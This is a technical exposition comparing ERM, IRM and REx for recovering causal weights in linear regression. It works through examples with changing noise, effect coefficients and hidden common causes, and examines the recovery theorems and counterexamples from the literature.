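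More environments of the same kind would not help, since (−0.5, 1) satisfies the condition for any σY². Adding REx's condition to IRM's would not help either, because the risks are also equal across environments. If the noise is Gaussian, even the full distribution of Y given the prediction is the same in every environment.

IRM recovers the causal weights when σ1² is less than 4σ2², or when the target noise is low enough for the causal weights to have the lower total risk. In the case with σ1² = 4, the second condition holds when the average σY² is below 2. The analyst cannot check either condition without knowing which input is the cause and how noisy each equation is.

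### Target noise and effect noise together

If σY² and σ2² both rise from one environment to the other, REx's condition has no solution. The target noise requires b = 1 and the effect noise requires b = 0. For example, let σY² be 1 and 9, and let σ2² be 1 and 3. The difference between the risks is

8(b − 1)² + 2b²,

which is always positive. The V-REx penalty still has a minimum, at b = 0.8, where the gap between the risks is 1.6. The penalty does not depend on a, since σ1² is constant. The total risk then gives a = 0.2. As the penalty weight grows, V-REx therefore approaches (0.2, 0.8), while ERM gives about (0.29, 0.71). So V-REx again puts more weight on the effect than ERM does, even though the effect noise is changing.

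Subtracting IRM's conditions gives 8b(b − 1) + 2b² = 0, so b is 0 or 0.8. No real a satisfies the condition in the individual environments when b = 0.8, so b must be 0, and IRM returns (1, 0).

Eastwood and colleagues list this combination of changes as having no equal-risk predictor, which is correct if the two variances vary independently or rise together. With only two environments and changes in opposite directions, such a predictor can exist. Let σY² rise from 1 to 9 while σ2² falls from 9 to 1. The difference between the risks is 8(b − 1)² − 8b², which is zero at b = 1/2. Minimising the total risk then gives a = 1/2. This solution satisfies REx's condition, but it is the same as ERM's and is not causal. IRM returns (1, 0) here too, because the difference between its conditions reduces to −8b = 0.

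### Changes in the cause alone

When only σ1² changes, all three methods return the same non-causal weights. For REx, the difference between the risks is a multiple of (a + b − 1)², so a + b = 1. On this line, the risk in each environment is

(1 − b)²·σY² + b²·σ2²,

which is lowest at b = σY²/(σY² + σ2²). With both variances equal to 1, REx returns (1/2, 1/2).

IRM's condition allows four predictors. The sum a + b can be 0 or 1, and b can be 0 or 1/2, so (a, b) can be (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, 1/2). The last has the lowest total risk, 1 compared with 2 for the causal weights. It is also the least-squares solution in each environment, so invariance gives no reason to drop X2. Adding environments that differ only in σ1² does not change this.

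Eastwood and colleagues mistakenly say that the REx solution in this case is causal if the target noise is smaller than the effect noise, anticausal if it is larger, and anywhere between the two if they are equal. The risk along the line a + b = 1 is quadratic in b, and its minimum lies between the two ends whenever both noises are positive. With equal noise of 1, the risk is 1 at either end and 0.5 in the middle. Their recovery theorem, restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), also excludes this case, because it assumes that no other equal-risk predictor has a risk as low as the causal one.

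An analyst who wants the causal weights therefore needs another kind of variation.

### Why two changes may need a third environment

A change in effect noise alone is enough for both methods, but with only two environments, changing σ1² and σ2² together is not always enough.

Let σ1² be 1 and 9, and σ2² be 1 and 2. The difference between the risks is 8(a + b − 1)² + b². A sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero, so REx returns (1, 0). The difference between IRM's conditions is

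8(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b² = 0.

Here the first term is negative when a + b lies between 0 and 1, so it can cancel the second term. Substituting b² = −8(a + b)(a + b − 1) into the condition for the first environment gives b = 0 or b = 8/15. The second value gives a non-causal predictor with (a, b) ≈ (0.43, 0.53). Its total risk is about 1.30, compared with 2 for the causal weights, so IRM selects it.

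This happens because the variance of the cause changes much more across environments than the variance of the effect noise. The environments are therefore close to the earlier case where only σ1² changes, so IRM's solution is close to (1/2, 1/2). REx does not have this problem as long as both variances change in the same direction, because its terms are squares.

REx's terms can cancel if the variances change in opposite directions. Suppose σ1² rises from 1 to 2 while σ2² falls from 2 to 1. REx then requires (a + b − 1)² = b², which describes two lines, a = 1 and a = 1 − 2b. The lowest total risk on each line is at b = 1/4, so REx has two solutions, (1, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.25). Both have a risk of 0.75 in each environment, while the causal weights have a risk of 1. IRM also fails to recover the causal weights, returning about (0.81, 0.25).

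Eastwood and colleagues say that REx recovers the causal weights when σ1² and σ2² change. This example shows that their statement holds only if the variances change in the same direction or there are enough environments to separate the changes. Here, a third environment in which both variances equal 1 is enough, because the terms for σ1² and σ2² must then each be zero, and both methods return (1, 0). In the previous example, a third environment with σ1² = 1 and σ2² = 2 would also make IRM recover the causal weights.

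### Changes in the effect's coefficient

So far the environments have differed only in their variances. The strength of the effect can also change, for example if two laboratories record X2 in different units. Let X2 = kY + N2. The risk becomes

R = (a + kb − 1)²·σ1² + (kb − 1)²·σY² + b²·σ2²,

and IRM's condition becomes

(a + kb)(a + kb − 1)·σ1² + kb(kb − 1)·σY² + b²·σ2² = 0.

Take k = 1 in one environment and k = 2 in the other, with all variances equal to 1. ERM solves the pooled normal equations

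2a + 3b = 2  
3a + 12b = 6,

which gives (0.4, 0.4). For REx, setting the two risks equal gives

b·(2 − a − 3b) = 0.

So either b = 0 or a = 2 − 3b. On the line b = 0, the best predictor is (1, 0), with a risk of 1 in each environment. On the line a = 2 − 3b, the risk is 6b² − 6b + 2, which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at b = 0.5. REx therefore returns (0.5, 0.5).

Subtracting IRM's two conditions gives

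b·(a + 3b − 1) = 0.

Again, b = 0 gives (1, 0). If b is not zero, then a = 1 − 3b, and substituting this into the condition for k = 1 gives 3b(2b − 1) = 0. The non-causal solution is therefore (−0.5, 0.5). Its risks are 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2, the same total as for the causal weights, so the IRM objective does not favour either solution.

A small change in target noise breaks the tie. For any feasible predictor under IRM, the error is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the risk is E[Y²] − E[Y·Ŷ]. Here the variance of Y is the same in both environments, and

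E[Y·Ŷ] = a·σ1² + kb·E[Y²].

Subtracting IRM's conditions for two coefficients k1 and k2, and dividing by b and by the difference between the coefficients, gives

2a·σ1² + (k1 + k2)·b·E[Y²] = E[Y²].

The left side is the sum of E[Y·Ŷ] over the two environments. The total risk of every feasible predictor with b ≠ 0 is therefore 2E[Y²] − E[Y²] = E[Y²] = σ1² + σY². The causal weights have a total risk of 2σY². If non-causal solutions exist and σY² is larger than σ1², IRM selects one of them.

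With k = 1 and 2, and σ1² = σ2² = 1, such solutions exist at every level of target noise. IRM therefore recovers the causal weights when σY² is below 1 and fails when it is above 1. At σY² = 2, its solutions are (1.048, 0.100) and (−0.704, 0.490), each with a total risk of 3, compared with 4 for the causal weights. Only the first is close to the causal weights, but both have the same IRM objective value.

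These extra solutions also satisfy the original linear problem, by Arjovsky's Theorem 4, so replacing IRM with its one-feature version does not cause them. With Gaussian noise, they would remain solutions even if the final predictor could be non-linear, because the conditional mean of Y given the prediction is then linear with slope 1 in both environments. In contrast, the one-feature version does add solutions in the two-bit model of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), where the inputs and the target each take two values. Any two different training environments identify the invariant predictors there under the original definition, but the one-feature version can select a predictor that relies on the non-invariant input even more than ERM does.

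### A third value of the coefficient

Adding an environment with k = 3 removes all the non-causal solutions. For fixed a and b, IRM's condition is quadratic in k, and the coefficient of k² is b²·(σ1² + σY²). A quadratic that is not identically zero has at most two roots, so if the condition holds at three different values of k, this coefficient must be zero, which means b = 0. IRM then returns (1, 0), whatever the target noise.

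The argument for REx is almost identical. For fixed weights, the risk is a quadratic in k with the same leading coefficient. If b is not zero, the risk can take any given value at no more than two values of k. Equal risks in three environments with different values of k therefore require b = 0, and minimising the total risk then gives a = 1. Krueger and colleagues use the same argument about roots to prove a recovery theorem for interventions that set an input to three different values.

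Three environments are sufficient but not always necessary. Two are enough for both methods if k = 1 in one and k = −1 in the other. ERM also returns (1, 0) in this case if each environment supplies the same amount of data, because the relation between X2 and Y has opposite signs in the two environments and cancels in the pooled data. With twice as much data from the environment with k = 1, the pooled relation would be positive and ERM would put some weight on X2 again.

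### A hidden common cause

Finally, suppose there is no effect among the inputs, but an unmeasured variable H influences both X1 and Y:

X1 = H + N1  
Y = X1 + H + NY.

The causal weight on X1 is 1, because raising X1 by one unit without touching H raises Y by one unit. Least squares overstates it, since a high X1 also suggests a high H. With Var(H) = 1, the regression slope in each environment is

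1 + 1/(1 + Var(N1)).

If Var(N1) is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, the slopes are 1.5 and 1.25. ERM on the pooled data gives 8/6, about 1.33.

With one input, IRM's condition requires a to be either zero or equal to the regression slope in every environment. The slopes differ, so a must be zero, and IRM discards the only input even though it is a cause of Y. The causal weight, a = 1, fails the condition because its error contains H, which is correlated with X1. Arjovsky and colleagues rule this out in their recovery theorem by assuming that the noise in Y is independent of Y's causes.

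The prediction error is (1 − a)·N1 + (2 − a)·H + NY, so the risk is

R = (1 − a)²·Var(N1) + (2 − a)²·Var(H) + σY².

The difference between the two risks is 2(1 − a)², so REx returns a = 1, the causal weight. REx recovers this weight because the environments differ only in N1, the part of X1 that does not depend on H. At a = 1, N1 cancels from the error, and the remaining error has the same variance in both environments.

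REx fails if the variance of H changes between environments while that of N1 stays fixed. Suppose Var(H) is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, and Var(N1) is 1 in both. The risks then differ by 2(2 − a)², so REx returns a = 2, twice the true causal effect. The regression slopes are 1.5 and 1.75, so IRM again returns zero, while ERM gives about 1.67. An analyst who sees only X1 and Y, and does not know whether the environments altered N1 or H, cannot tell from equal risks alone whether REx has found the causal weight.

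## Theorems that guarantee recovery

Solving the equations by hand soon becomes impractical with more than two inputs, but several theorems give conditions under which a method must return the causal weights. These theorems assume unlimited data and an unlimited penalty.

Write v* for the causal weights and ε for the target noise, so that Y = v*·X + ε. The error of a predictor v is then ε − (v − v*)·X. Let S_e = E_e[XXᵀ] as before, and let the vector c_e = E_e[Xε] hold the covariance of each input with the target noise. The risk is

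R_e(v) = E_e[ε²] − 2(v − v*)·c_e + (v − v*)ᵀ S_e (v − v*),

and half its gradient is S_e(v − v*) − c_e. An effect of Y contains ε, so its entry in c_e is usually not zero. The entry for a cause is zero unless a hidden variable influences both that cause and Y. If c_e is zero, least squares in that environment gives v*. Otherwise it gives something else.

### When ERM needs no help

Setting the sum of the gradients to zero gives the ERM solution for equal amounts of data:

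v − v* = (Σ_e S_e)⁻¹ Σ_e c_e.

ERM therefore recovers the causal weights if and only if the vectors c_e add up to zero, provided the inverse exists. This requires that no input is an exact linear combination of the others. *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) contains the corresponding lemma: the causal weights are the unique minimiser of the squared error if E[XXᵀ] is positive definite.

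*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cases by how much information the invariant features carry about Y. Features are invariant if the expected value of Y given those features is the same function in every environment. In the models considered here, these features are the causes. They are fully informative if the other inputs add no information about Y once we know the invariant features, and partially informative otherwise.

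In the model with one cause and one effect, X1 is only partially informative, because X2 contains the target noise. If X2 is instead a by-product of the cause, with X2 = X1 + N2, it still predicts Y, and the slope of a regression of Y on X2 alone, σ1²/(σ1² + σ2²), still changes between environments. But X2 is now uncorrelated with the target noise, so X1 is fully informative and ERM returns (1, 0) even from a single environment. An unstable correlation between a feature and Y therefore does not by itself bias a regression that also includes the causes.

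For linear regression, the summary table of Ahuja and colleagues comes down to two rows:

| Invariant features | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | succeeds | succeeds |
| Partially informative | fails | succeeds |

A predictor succeeds here if its risk never exceeds the upper limit on the target noise variance, however the input distribution changes. If the spurious features can take any value, only the causal weights succeed. When the causes are fully informative, the causal weights are the least-squares solution in every environment, so they satisfy IRM's condition and minimise the total risk, and IRM has no advantage over ERM.

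In the second row, IRM's success requires more than 2d environments that satisfy the diversity condition described below, and another table in the same paper lists IRM as succeeding "sometimes". Ahuja and colleagues state that ERM fails if the target noise is correlated with the spurious features in at least one environment. This claim is slightly too strong, because the correlations can cancel in the pooled data, as they did in the earlier example with k = 1 and k = −1.

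The results in the table differ for classification, where ERM and IRM can both fail even with fully informative features. Many linear classifiers can make no errors on the training data and still disagree on other inputs. In regression, the squared error has a unique minimum if the inputs vary in every direction, so the training data determine one set of weights for all inputs.

### IRM's recovery theorem

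When the effects do carry extra information, the main guarantee for IRM is Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues (2019). Their model is

Y = Z1·γ + ε,  X = S(Z1, Z2).

Here Z1 contains the causes, γ their weights, and Z2 the remaining variables, such as effects of Y. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1, but Z2 may depend on Z1 and ε in any way. The matrix S may mix the variables, so that each observed input is a sum of causes and effects. The theorem only requires that some matrix S̃ extracts Z1 from X. The causal weights on the observed inputs are then v* = S̃ᵀγ, which equals (γ, 0) if nothing is mixed.

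The theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular interventions, and the variance of ε may change between environments. In return, the environments must be diverse enough, a condition that Arjovsky and colleagues call linear general position. Environments lie in linear general position of degree r if

1. their number exceeds d − r + d/r, and
2. at every v other than v*, the vectors S_e(v − v*) − c_e, one for each training environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

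These vectors are half the gradients of the risks, so the second requirement is that the gradients point in sufficiently different directions everywhere except at the causal weights.

To prove this, suppose that a representation Φ of rank r has a final predictor w that is optimal in every training environment, and let v = Φᵀw. Changing w cannot lower the risk in any training environment, so Φ maps the gradient of each risk at v to zero. Since Φ has d columns and rank r, the vectors it maps to zero form a space of d − r dimensions. If v were not v*, the gradients would span more than d − r dimensions and could not all lie in that space. Hence v = v*, and the predictor is also invariant in environments outside the training data.

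### How many environments IRM needs

The number d − r + d/r comes from counting dimensions. The gradients of m environments form the rows of an m × d matrix. For its rank to fall to d − r, its entries must satisfy r(m − d + r) independent equations, but the weights v have only d free entries. If r(m − d + r) is larger than d, there is typically no solution. This condition is equivalent to m > d − r + d/r.

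For ten inputs the requirement is:

| Rank r | d − r + d/r | Environments if "more than" | Environments if "at least" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 | 10.33 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 3.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.11 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns differ because the paper is inconsistent. Assumption 8, which defines linear general position, requires more than d − r + d/r environments, while Theorem 9 requires at least that many. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the theorem with "at least", and *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) repeats the assumption with the strict inequality. The two versions give different minimum numbers of environments only when r divides d.

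The case r = d shows that the strict version is correct. Under "at least", one environment would be enough. But its gradient is zero at its least-squares weights, which differ from the causal weights if c_e is nonzero, so it fails the second requirement for every choice of S_e. Two environments usually have different least-squares weights, so no weights make both gradients zero.

The theorem requires fewer environments when the representation Φ has a higher rank, but the analyst cannot choose the rank freely. At the causal weights the gradient is −2c_e, so Φ must map every c_e to zero. The highest possible rank is therefore d minus the dimension of the span of the vectors c_e. Suppose five of the ten inputs are effects of Y, and the influence of Y on each of them changes independently across at least five environments. The vectors c_e then span five dimensions, so the rank is at most five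 and the theorem requires at least eight environments.

IRMv1 uses a single feature, so the row for r = 1 applies unless we know more about its solution. With 20 environments in general position, the only feasible predictors are v* and v = 0. The risk term then selects v*, which has the lower risk because predicting zero leaves the variation due to the causes unexplained.

Inspecting the trained predictor may give a better result. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues implies that an invariant v is compatible with any Φ that maps all the gradients at v to zero and does not discard v. If the gradients from three environments all lie along one line, one such Φ has rank nine. If the environments are also in general position of degree nine, v must be causal.

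Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. For IRMv1, counting equations and unknowns also gives a smaller number than the theorem does. For any fixed v other than 0 and v*, the condition v·∇R_e(v) = 0 is one linear equation in the entries of S_e. With m environments, v must satisfy m such equations but has only d free entries, so for almost all choices of S_e no unwanted solution remains once m exceeds d. Ten inputs therefore need 11 environments instead of 20. For classification, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a bound on the number of environments that is linear in the number of spurious features, with a matching lower bound.

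### Why environments from one model may not be diverse enough

General position seems easy to satisfy. Arjovsky and colleagues prove in Theorem 10 that if the number of environments exceeds d − r + d/r, then for any fixed vectors c_e, the matrices S_e that violate the condition form a set of measure zero. Matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost never violate it.

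Environments in practice do not arise this way. With ten inputs, S_e has 55 distinct entries. If the environments are versions of one structural equation model that differ only in a single noise variance, all their matrices lie on a line in this 55-dimensional space. A line has measure zero, so Theorem 10 guarantees nothing about these matrices.

General position fails whenever the environments come from a linear structural equation model and differ only in noise variances, and the inputs include a direct effect of Y. Solving that effect's equation for Y gives a predictor whose error is the effect's noise multiplied by a constant. Because the model's coefficients are fixed, this noise reaches the inputs in the same proportions in every environment, so the gradients are all multiples of one vector. They span only one dimension, however many such environments are added, while the theorem requires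 at least two for any rank below d.

In the model with one cause and one effect, this predictor is (0, 1). The gradient at (0, 1) is (0, 2σ2²), whose direction does not depend on the three variances. The theorem therefore covers none of the earlier examples in which only variances changed, including those where IRM returned the causal weights.

General position is thus sufficient for recovery but not necessary. It rules out gradients that line up anywhere away from v*, but an unwanted IRM solution also needs those gradients to be perpendicular to v. At (0, 1), v·∇R_e(v) is 2σ2², which is nonzero, so this predictor is not an IRM solution even though general position fails there.

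Changing only the coefficient k of the effect is not enough either. With all variances equal to 1, the gradient at (2, 0) is (2, 0) for every k. Changing both k and σ1² works, and almost any four such environments satisfy the condition.

### REx with three interventions on each input

The theorems for REx assume more about the environments and the target noise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) assumes that the inputs include all causes of Y, environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and the noise level of Y is the same at all input values. The last assumption matters because an intervention can change how often each input value occurs. If Y were noisier at some values than others, the average risk of the correct predictor would change with those frequencies.

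Theorem 1 applies to a linear structural equation model with do-interventions on single inputs. If the training environments include three distinct do-interventions on each input, any predictor with equal risks in all environments has the causal weights. The appendix assumes Gaussian noise, but the proof uses only means and variances.

For the proof, suppose that a predictor has equal risks but some wrong weights. Write α_i for the true weight of input X_i minus its estimated weight, so that the prediction error is Σ_i α_i·X_i + ε. Among the inputs with wrong weights, choose one, X_j, that has no other such input downstream. Now hold X_j at the value x. The error becomes

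α_j·x + Σ_{i≠j} α_i·X_i + ε.

Fixing X_j can only affect variables downstream of it, and none of those appear in the sum with a nonzero α_i. The remaining terms therefore have the same distribution for every x. The risk is

α_j²·x² + 2α_j·x·E[Σ_{i≠j} α_i·X_i + ε] + a constant.

This is a quadratic in x with a positive leading coefficient, so it takes any given value for at most two values of x. Three distinct interventions therefore cannot all have the same risk, which contradicts the assumption.

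Krueger and colleagues adapted this proof from Peters and colleagues, whose method compares the whole distribution of the residuals and needs only one suitable intervention on each input. Their proof needs two more because it compares only the average squared error. But if the other variables have mean zero, two values of different size are enough, because the middle term vanishes and only x and −x give equal risks.

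The model with one cause and one effect can show what the theorem adds to ERM. Let all noise variances equal 1, and hold each input in turn at −1, 0 and 1, which makes six environments. The risks are

(1 − a − b)²·x² + (1 − b)² + b² when X1 = x,  
(1 − a)² + 1 + b²·x² when X2 = x.

Equal risks under the interventions on X2 require b = 0, and equal risks under those on X1 then require a = 1. ERM on the same data gives (a, b) ≈ (0.87, 0.33), because X2 still contains the target's noise in the three environments where the experimenter fixes only X1. Equal risks determine both weights here without minimising the total risk, unlike in the earlier examples where the effect noise changed.

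Interventions of this kind are hard to obtain in many applications. For example, an analyst with records from ten hospitals cannot assume that each input was held constant at three different values while the other equations stayed the same. If the inputs are mixtures of causes and effects, holding one input constant may not correspond to any single change in the underlying model.

### REx over every possible intervention

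Theorem 2 of Krueger and colleagues drops the assumption of linearity and allows an arbitrary model and any predictor that outputs a probability distribution for Y. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the lowest expected loss. The theorem states that a predictor that satisfies REx over all possible interventions on the inputs must output the true distribution of Y given its causes.

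The proof shows that the true distribution has equal risk in every environment because the noise level is constant. Any other predictor must differ from it at some point x. The set of environments includes one in which an experimenter holds all the inputs at x, and the other predictor has a higher risk there, so it cannot have the lowest common risk.

This argument needs a separate environment for every point x, so the set of environments is uncountably infinite. Krueger and colleagues describe the theorem as providing insight only. They add that ERM would not generally recover the causal mechanism even with this set, because the ERM solution depends on how much data comes from each environment.

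For linear regression with squared error, a finite set is enough. If an experimenter holds all inputs at the point x, the risk is

((v* − v)·x)² + σY².

If one environment sets all d inputs to 0, and each of d others sets a different input to 1 and the rest to 0, then equal risks force every weight to its causal value, so d + 1 environments suffice. But ERM also recovers the causal weights from these data, because the experimenter sets every input without regard to the target noise, which makes c_e zero in every environment. REx is useful only when the interventions leave some inputs affected by Y.

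### The lowest risk among predictors with equal risks

A later theorem replaces the list of interventions with a condition on covariances. It comes from a 2022 paper by Eastwood and colleagues, who propose minimising a chosen quantile of the risks across environments. They show that, as the quantile approaches 100 per cent, their method returns the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risks across environments, provided a suitable one exists. REx has the same limit as its penalty grows without bound, so the theorem also applies to REx. The theorem appears as Theorem 6.4 in co-author Alexander Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, with the proof in Appendix F.

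The theorem assumes that Y is a linear function of the observed inputs plus noise, that the predictor is linear, and that the causal weights have the same risk in every environment. The inputs themselves may come from non-linear equations. Write δ = v − v* and define the excess risk of v over the causal weights as

D_e(δ) = δᵀ S_e δ − 2δ·c_e.

Eastwood and colleagues use covariances in place of S_e, which makes no difference if the inputs have mean zero. Their condition on the environments is that

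D_1(δ) = D_2(δ) = … = D_m(δ) ≤ 0

has only the solution δ = 0. In other words, no other predictor may have equal risks that are as low as the causal risk.

The causal weights have equal risks across environments, so another predictor has equal risks only if its excess risk over the causal weights is the same in every environment. If it also has the lowest risk among equal-risk predictors, this excess cannot be positive. The condition then implies δ = 0.

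The condition cannot be weakened. If some nonzero δ satisfied it, the corresponding predictor would have equal risks at least as low as the causal ones, and REx would not favour the causal weights over that predictor. The theorem therefore restates the problem more than it solves it. It still helps identify which environments are informative, but the analyst cannot check the condition directly because c_e depends on the unknown target noise. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the generality of the condition "comes at the cost of abstraction".

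In the model with one cause and one effect, the excess risk is

D = (1 − a − b)²·σ1² + (b² − 2b)·σY² + b²·σ2².

If only σ2² changes, equal risks again require b = 0. Then D = (1 − a)²·σ1², which is positive unless a = 1, so the condition holds. If only σ1² changes, equal risks require a + b = 1. With the other variances equal to 1, D = 2b² − 2b, which is negative for every b between 0 and 1, so the condition fails.

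The theorem also shows that REx can need far fewer environments than Theorem 1 suggests. Take a linear structural equation model with any number of inputs, and two environments that differ only in that every input has a larger noise variance of its own in the second. The coefficients and the target noise are the same, so c_e does not change, and

D_2(δ) − D_1(δ) = δᵀ(S_2 − S_1)δ.

The extra noise increases the variance of the inputs in every direction, so the matrix S_2 − S_1 is positive definite. The difference in risk is therefore zero only at δ = 0, and REx recovers the causal weights from two environments. This requires all the variances to change in the same direction. In the earlier example, σ1² rose while σ2² fell, and REx gave a non-causal answer.

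The theorem can still apply when there are hidden common causes, because it allows the noise in Y to be correlated with the causes. It covers the earlier example with a hidden variable H when only N1 changes, but not when the variance of H changes, because that also changes the causal risk.

### The assumptions compared

The table lists what each result allows. A hidden common cause here means an unobserved variable that influences both Y and one of Y's causes.

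| | ERM | IRM, Theorem 9 | REx, Theorem 1 | REx, Theorem 2 | Lowest equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed | allowed if the causal risk is stable and the covariance condition holds |
| Changing target noise | allowed | allowed | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Mixed inputs | allowed | allowed | not allowed | not allowed | outside the theorem as stated, but the same algebra applies |
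| Number of environments | one is enough | more than d − r + d/r | three for each input | uncountably many | depends on the changes; two can be enough |
| Type of environments | inputs uncorrelated with the target noise in the pooled data | linear general position of degree r | do-interventions on single inputs | all interventions on the inputs | no other predictor has equal risks as low as the causal risk |

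## Counterexamples and limits

With too few environments, or environments of the wrong kind, a method can solve its optimisation problem exactly and still put weight on a feature that Y causes. Several papers construct such cases. Some of these papers study binary classification, and their conclusions carry over only partly to linear regression.

### Fewer environments than spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analyse a classification model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label Y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given Y, two groups of features follow normal distributions:

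Z_c ~ N(Y·μ_c, σ_c²·I)  
Z_s ~ N(Y·μ_e, σ_e²·I).

The features in Z_c are invariant, because μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment. The d_s features in Z_s are spurious, because μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment e. The analyst observes all the features through a function that loses no information. The model generates the label first, but the label could equally be an effect of Z_c, since its log-odds are a fixed linear function of Z_c. The goal is the best classifier that uses Z_c alone.

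For linear functions and m training environments, the result has two parts:

- If m > d_s, then under mild non-degeneracy conditions every feasible representation with a non-zero final classifier ignores Z_s. IRM therefore returns the best classifier based on Z_c.
- If m ≤ d_s and the mean vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some feasible representation uses Z_s and has a lower risk than that classifier. IRM therefore returns something else.

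To prove the claim for m ≤ d_s, Rosenfeld and his co-authors construct a harmful feature p·Z_s. They choose a unit vector p and a number κ so that p·μ_e = κ·σ_e² in every environment. These m linear equations have a solution because the m mean vectors are linearly independent. Given Y, the feature has mean Y·κ·σ_e² and variance σ_e². The best logistic weight on such a feature is twice the mean divided by the variance, which is 2κ in every environment. The feature therefore satisfies IRM's constraint even though its distribution changes between environments. It also carries information about Y that Z_c lacks, so using it lowers the risk.

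Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when m ≤ d_s, there is a feasible classifier that ignores Z_c and uses only spurious features. Unless the classes are very unbalanced, it makes fewer errors than the invariant classifier in every environment where p·Z_s separates the two classes better than Z_c does. They add that versions of all their results hold for REx and similar methods.

Rosenfeld and colleagues require fewer environments than Arjovsky's Theorem 9. With ten features, five of them spurious, six environments are enough, compared with eight under Theorem 9 for a representation of rank five. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that Theorem 9 doesn't connect the rank of the representation to the objective, so it gives no guarantee for the solution that IRM finds.

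If the observed inputs are a non-linear function of the features, extra environments help only if they nearly cover the range of possible environments. The paper constructs a predictor that uses only Z_c near the training means and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Almost all training data lie near those means, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny and shrinks exponentially as d_s grows. In a new environment far from the training means, the predictor matches ERM on nearly all data. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, it misclassifies at least about 97.5 per cent of cases.

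In reply, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that this construction needs environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. A linear regression cannot fail this way because it uses the same weights in every region.

### Two effects in a linear regression

The result for m ≤ d_s has a close counterpart in regression. Take one cause and two effects, with all noise variances equal to 1:

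Y = X1 + NY  
X2 = k2·Y + N2  
X3 = k3·Y + N3

Let (k2, k3) be (1, 2) in one environment and (2, 1) in the other. The strength of each effect changes, but X2 + X3 = 3Y + N2 + N3 in both environments. The joint distribution of X1, X2 + X3 and Y is therefore the same in both, and so is the distribution of errors for any predictor that uses only X1 and X2 + X3.

Least squares on X1 and X2 + X3 gives the weights (2/11, 3/11, 3/11) on the three inputs. These weights satisfy both IRM's and REx's conditions, and their risk is 2/11 in each environment, compared with 1 for the causal weights. They are also the ERM solution, because exchanging X2 and X3 only exchanges the two environments. All three methods therefore return the same wrong weights. As in the classification model, a predictor can be feasible for both IRM and REx without using the cause. One example is 0.3·(X2 + X3), which has a risk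 of 0.2.

The result for m > d_s does not carry over, as adding environments one at a time shows:

| Environments (k2, k3) | ERM | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 1) | (0.18, 0.27, 0.27) | (0.18, 0.27, 0.27) | (0.18, 0.27, 0.27) |
| the same and (1, 1) | (0.26, 0.28, 0.28) | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| the same and (3, 3) | (0.35, 0.19, 0.19) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

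Three environments outnumber the two effects, yet neither method recovers the causal weights. To see why, write a, b2 and b3 for the weights and h = b2·k2 + b3·k3 for the total influence of Y on the prediction through its effects. IRM's condition is

(a + h)(a + h − 1) + h(h − 1) + b2² + b3² = 0,

which, like the risk, is quadratic in h. As in the earlier argument about k, both methods can therefore allow two different values of h. With b2 = b3 = b, the three environments give only the values 3b, 3b and 2b. In the fourth environment h is 6b, and no other choice of b2 and b3 reduces the four environments to two values, so both effects must have weight zero.

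The classification model has no such double solutions when the noise level is constant. The best weight on a feature is then proportional to the feature's mean given the label, so two different means cannot give the same weight. In regression, the general count from the previous section applies, and more than d environments suffice for almost all covariance matrices. In this example d is 3, and four environments are enough.

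In regression too, the lower limit on the number of environments holds only when the effects change strength in different proportions. If the strengths stay fixed and every input receives more noise instead, REx needs only two environments for any number of inputs, as shown earlier.

### Invariance to rescaling

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella, Sutherland and Srebro give an example where IRMv1's condition remains too weak with any number of environments. Y, X1 and X2 are each 1 or −1, and Y is equally likely to be either. X1 differs from Y with probability 0.1 in every environment. X2 differs from Y with probability q, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. X1 is therefore the better predictor in both.

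Write r = 1 − 2q, so that r is 0.6 and 0.5. Then E[X1·Y] = 0.8, E[X2·Y] = r and E[X1·X2] = 0.8r. A predictor a·X1 + b·X2 is invariant to rescaling if

a² + b² + 1.6·abr = 0.8a + br.

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 1.6·ab = b, so either b = 0 or a = 0.625. If b = 0, then a = 0.8 or the predictor is zero. If a = 0.625, the terms in r cancel, leaving b² = 0.109 and b = ±0.33. These two extra solutions therefore satisfy the condition at every value of q, so adding more environments of this kind cannot remove them.

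The table gives the squared error in the two training environments and in a new one where X2 usually has the wrong sign:

| Method | Weights | q = 0.2 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.69, 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRM, unrestricted final predictor | (0.80, 0) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRM, one feature | (0.625, 0.33) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

(These figures are twice the losses in the paper, which halves the squared error. The paper prints 0.28 for ERM at q = 0.9, but its predictor gives 0.30.)

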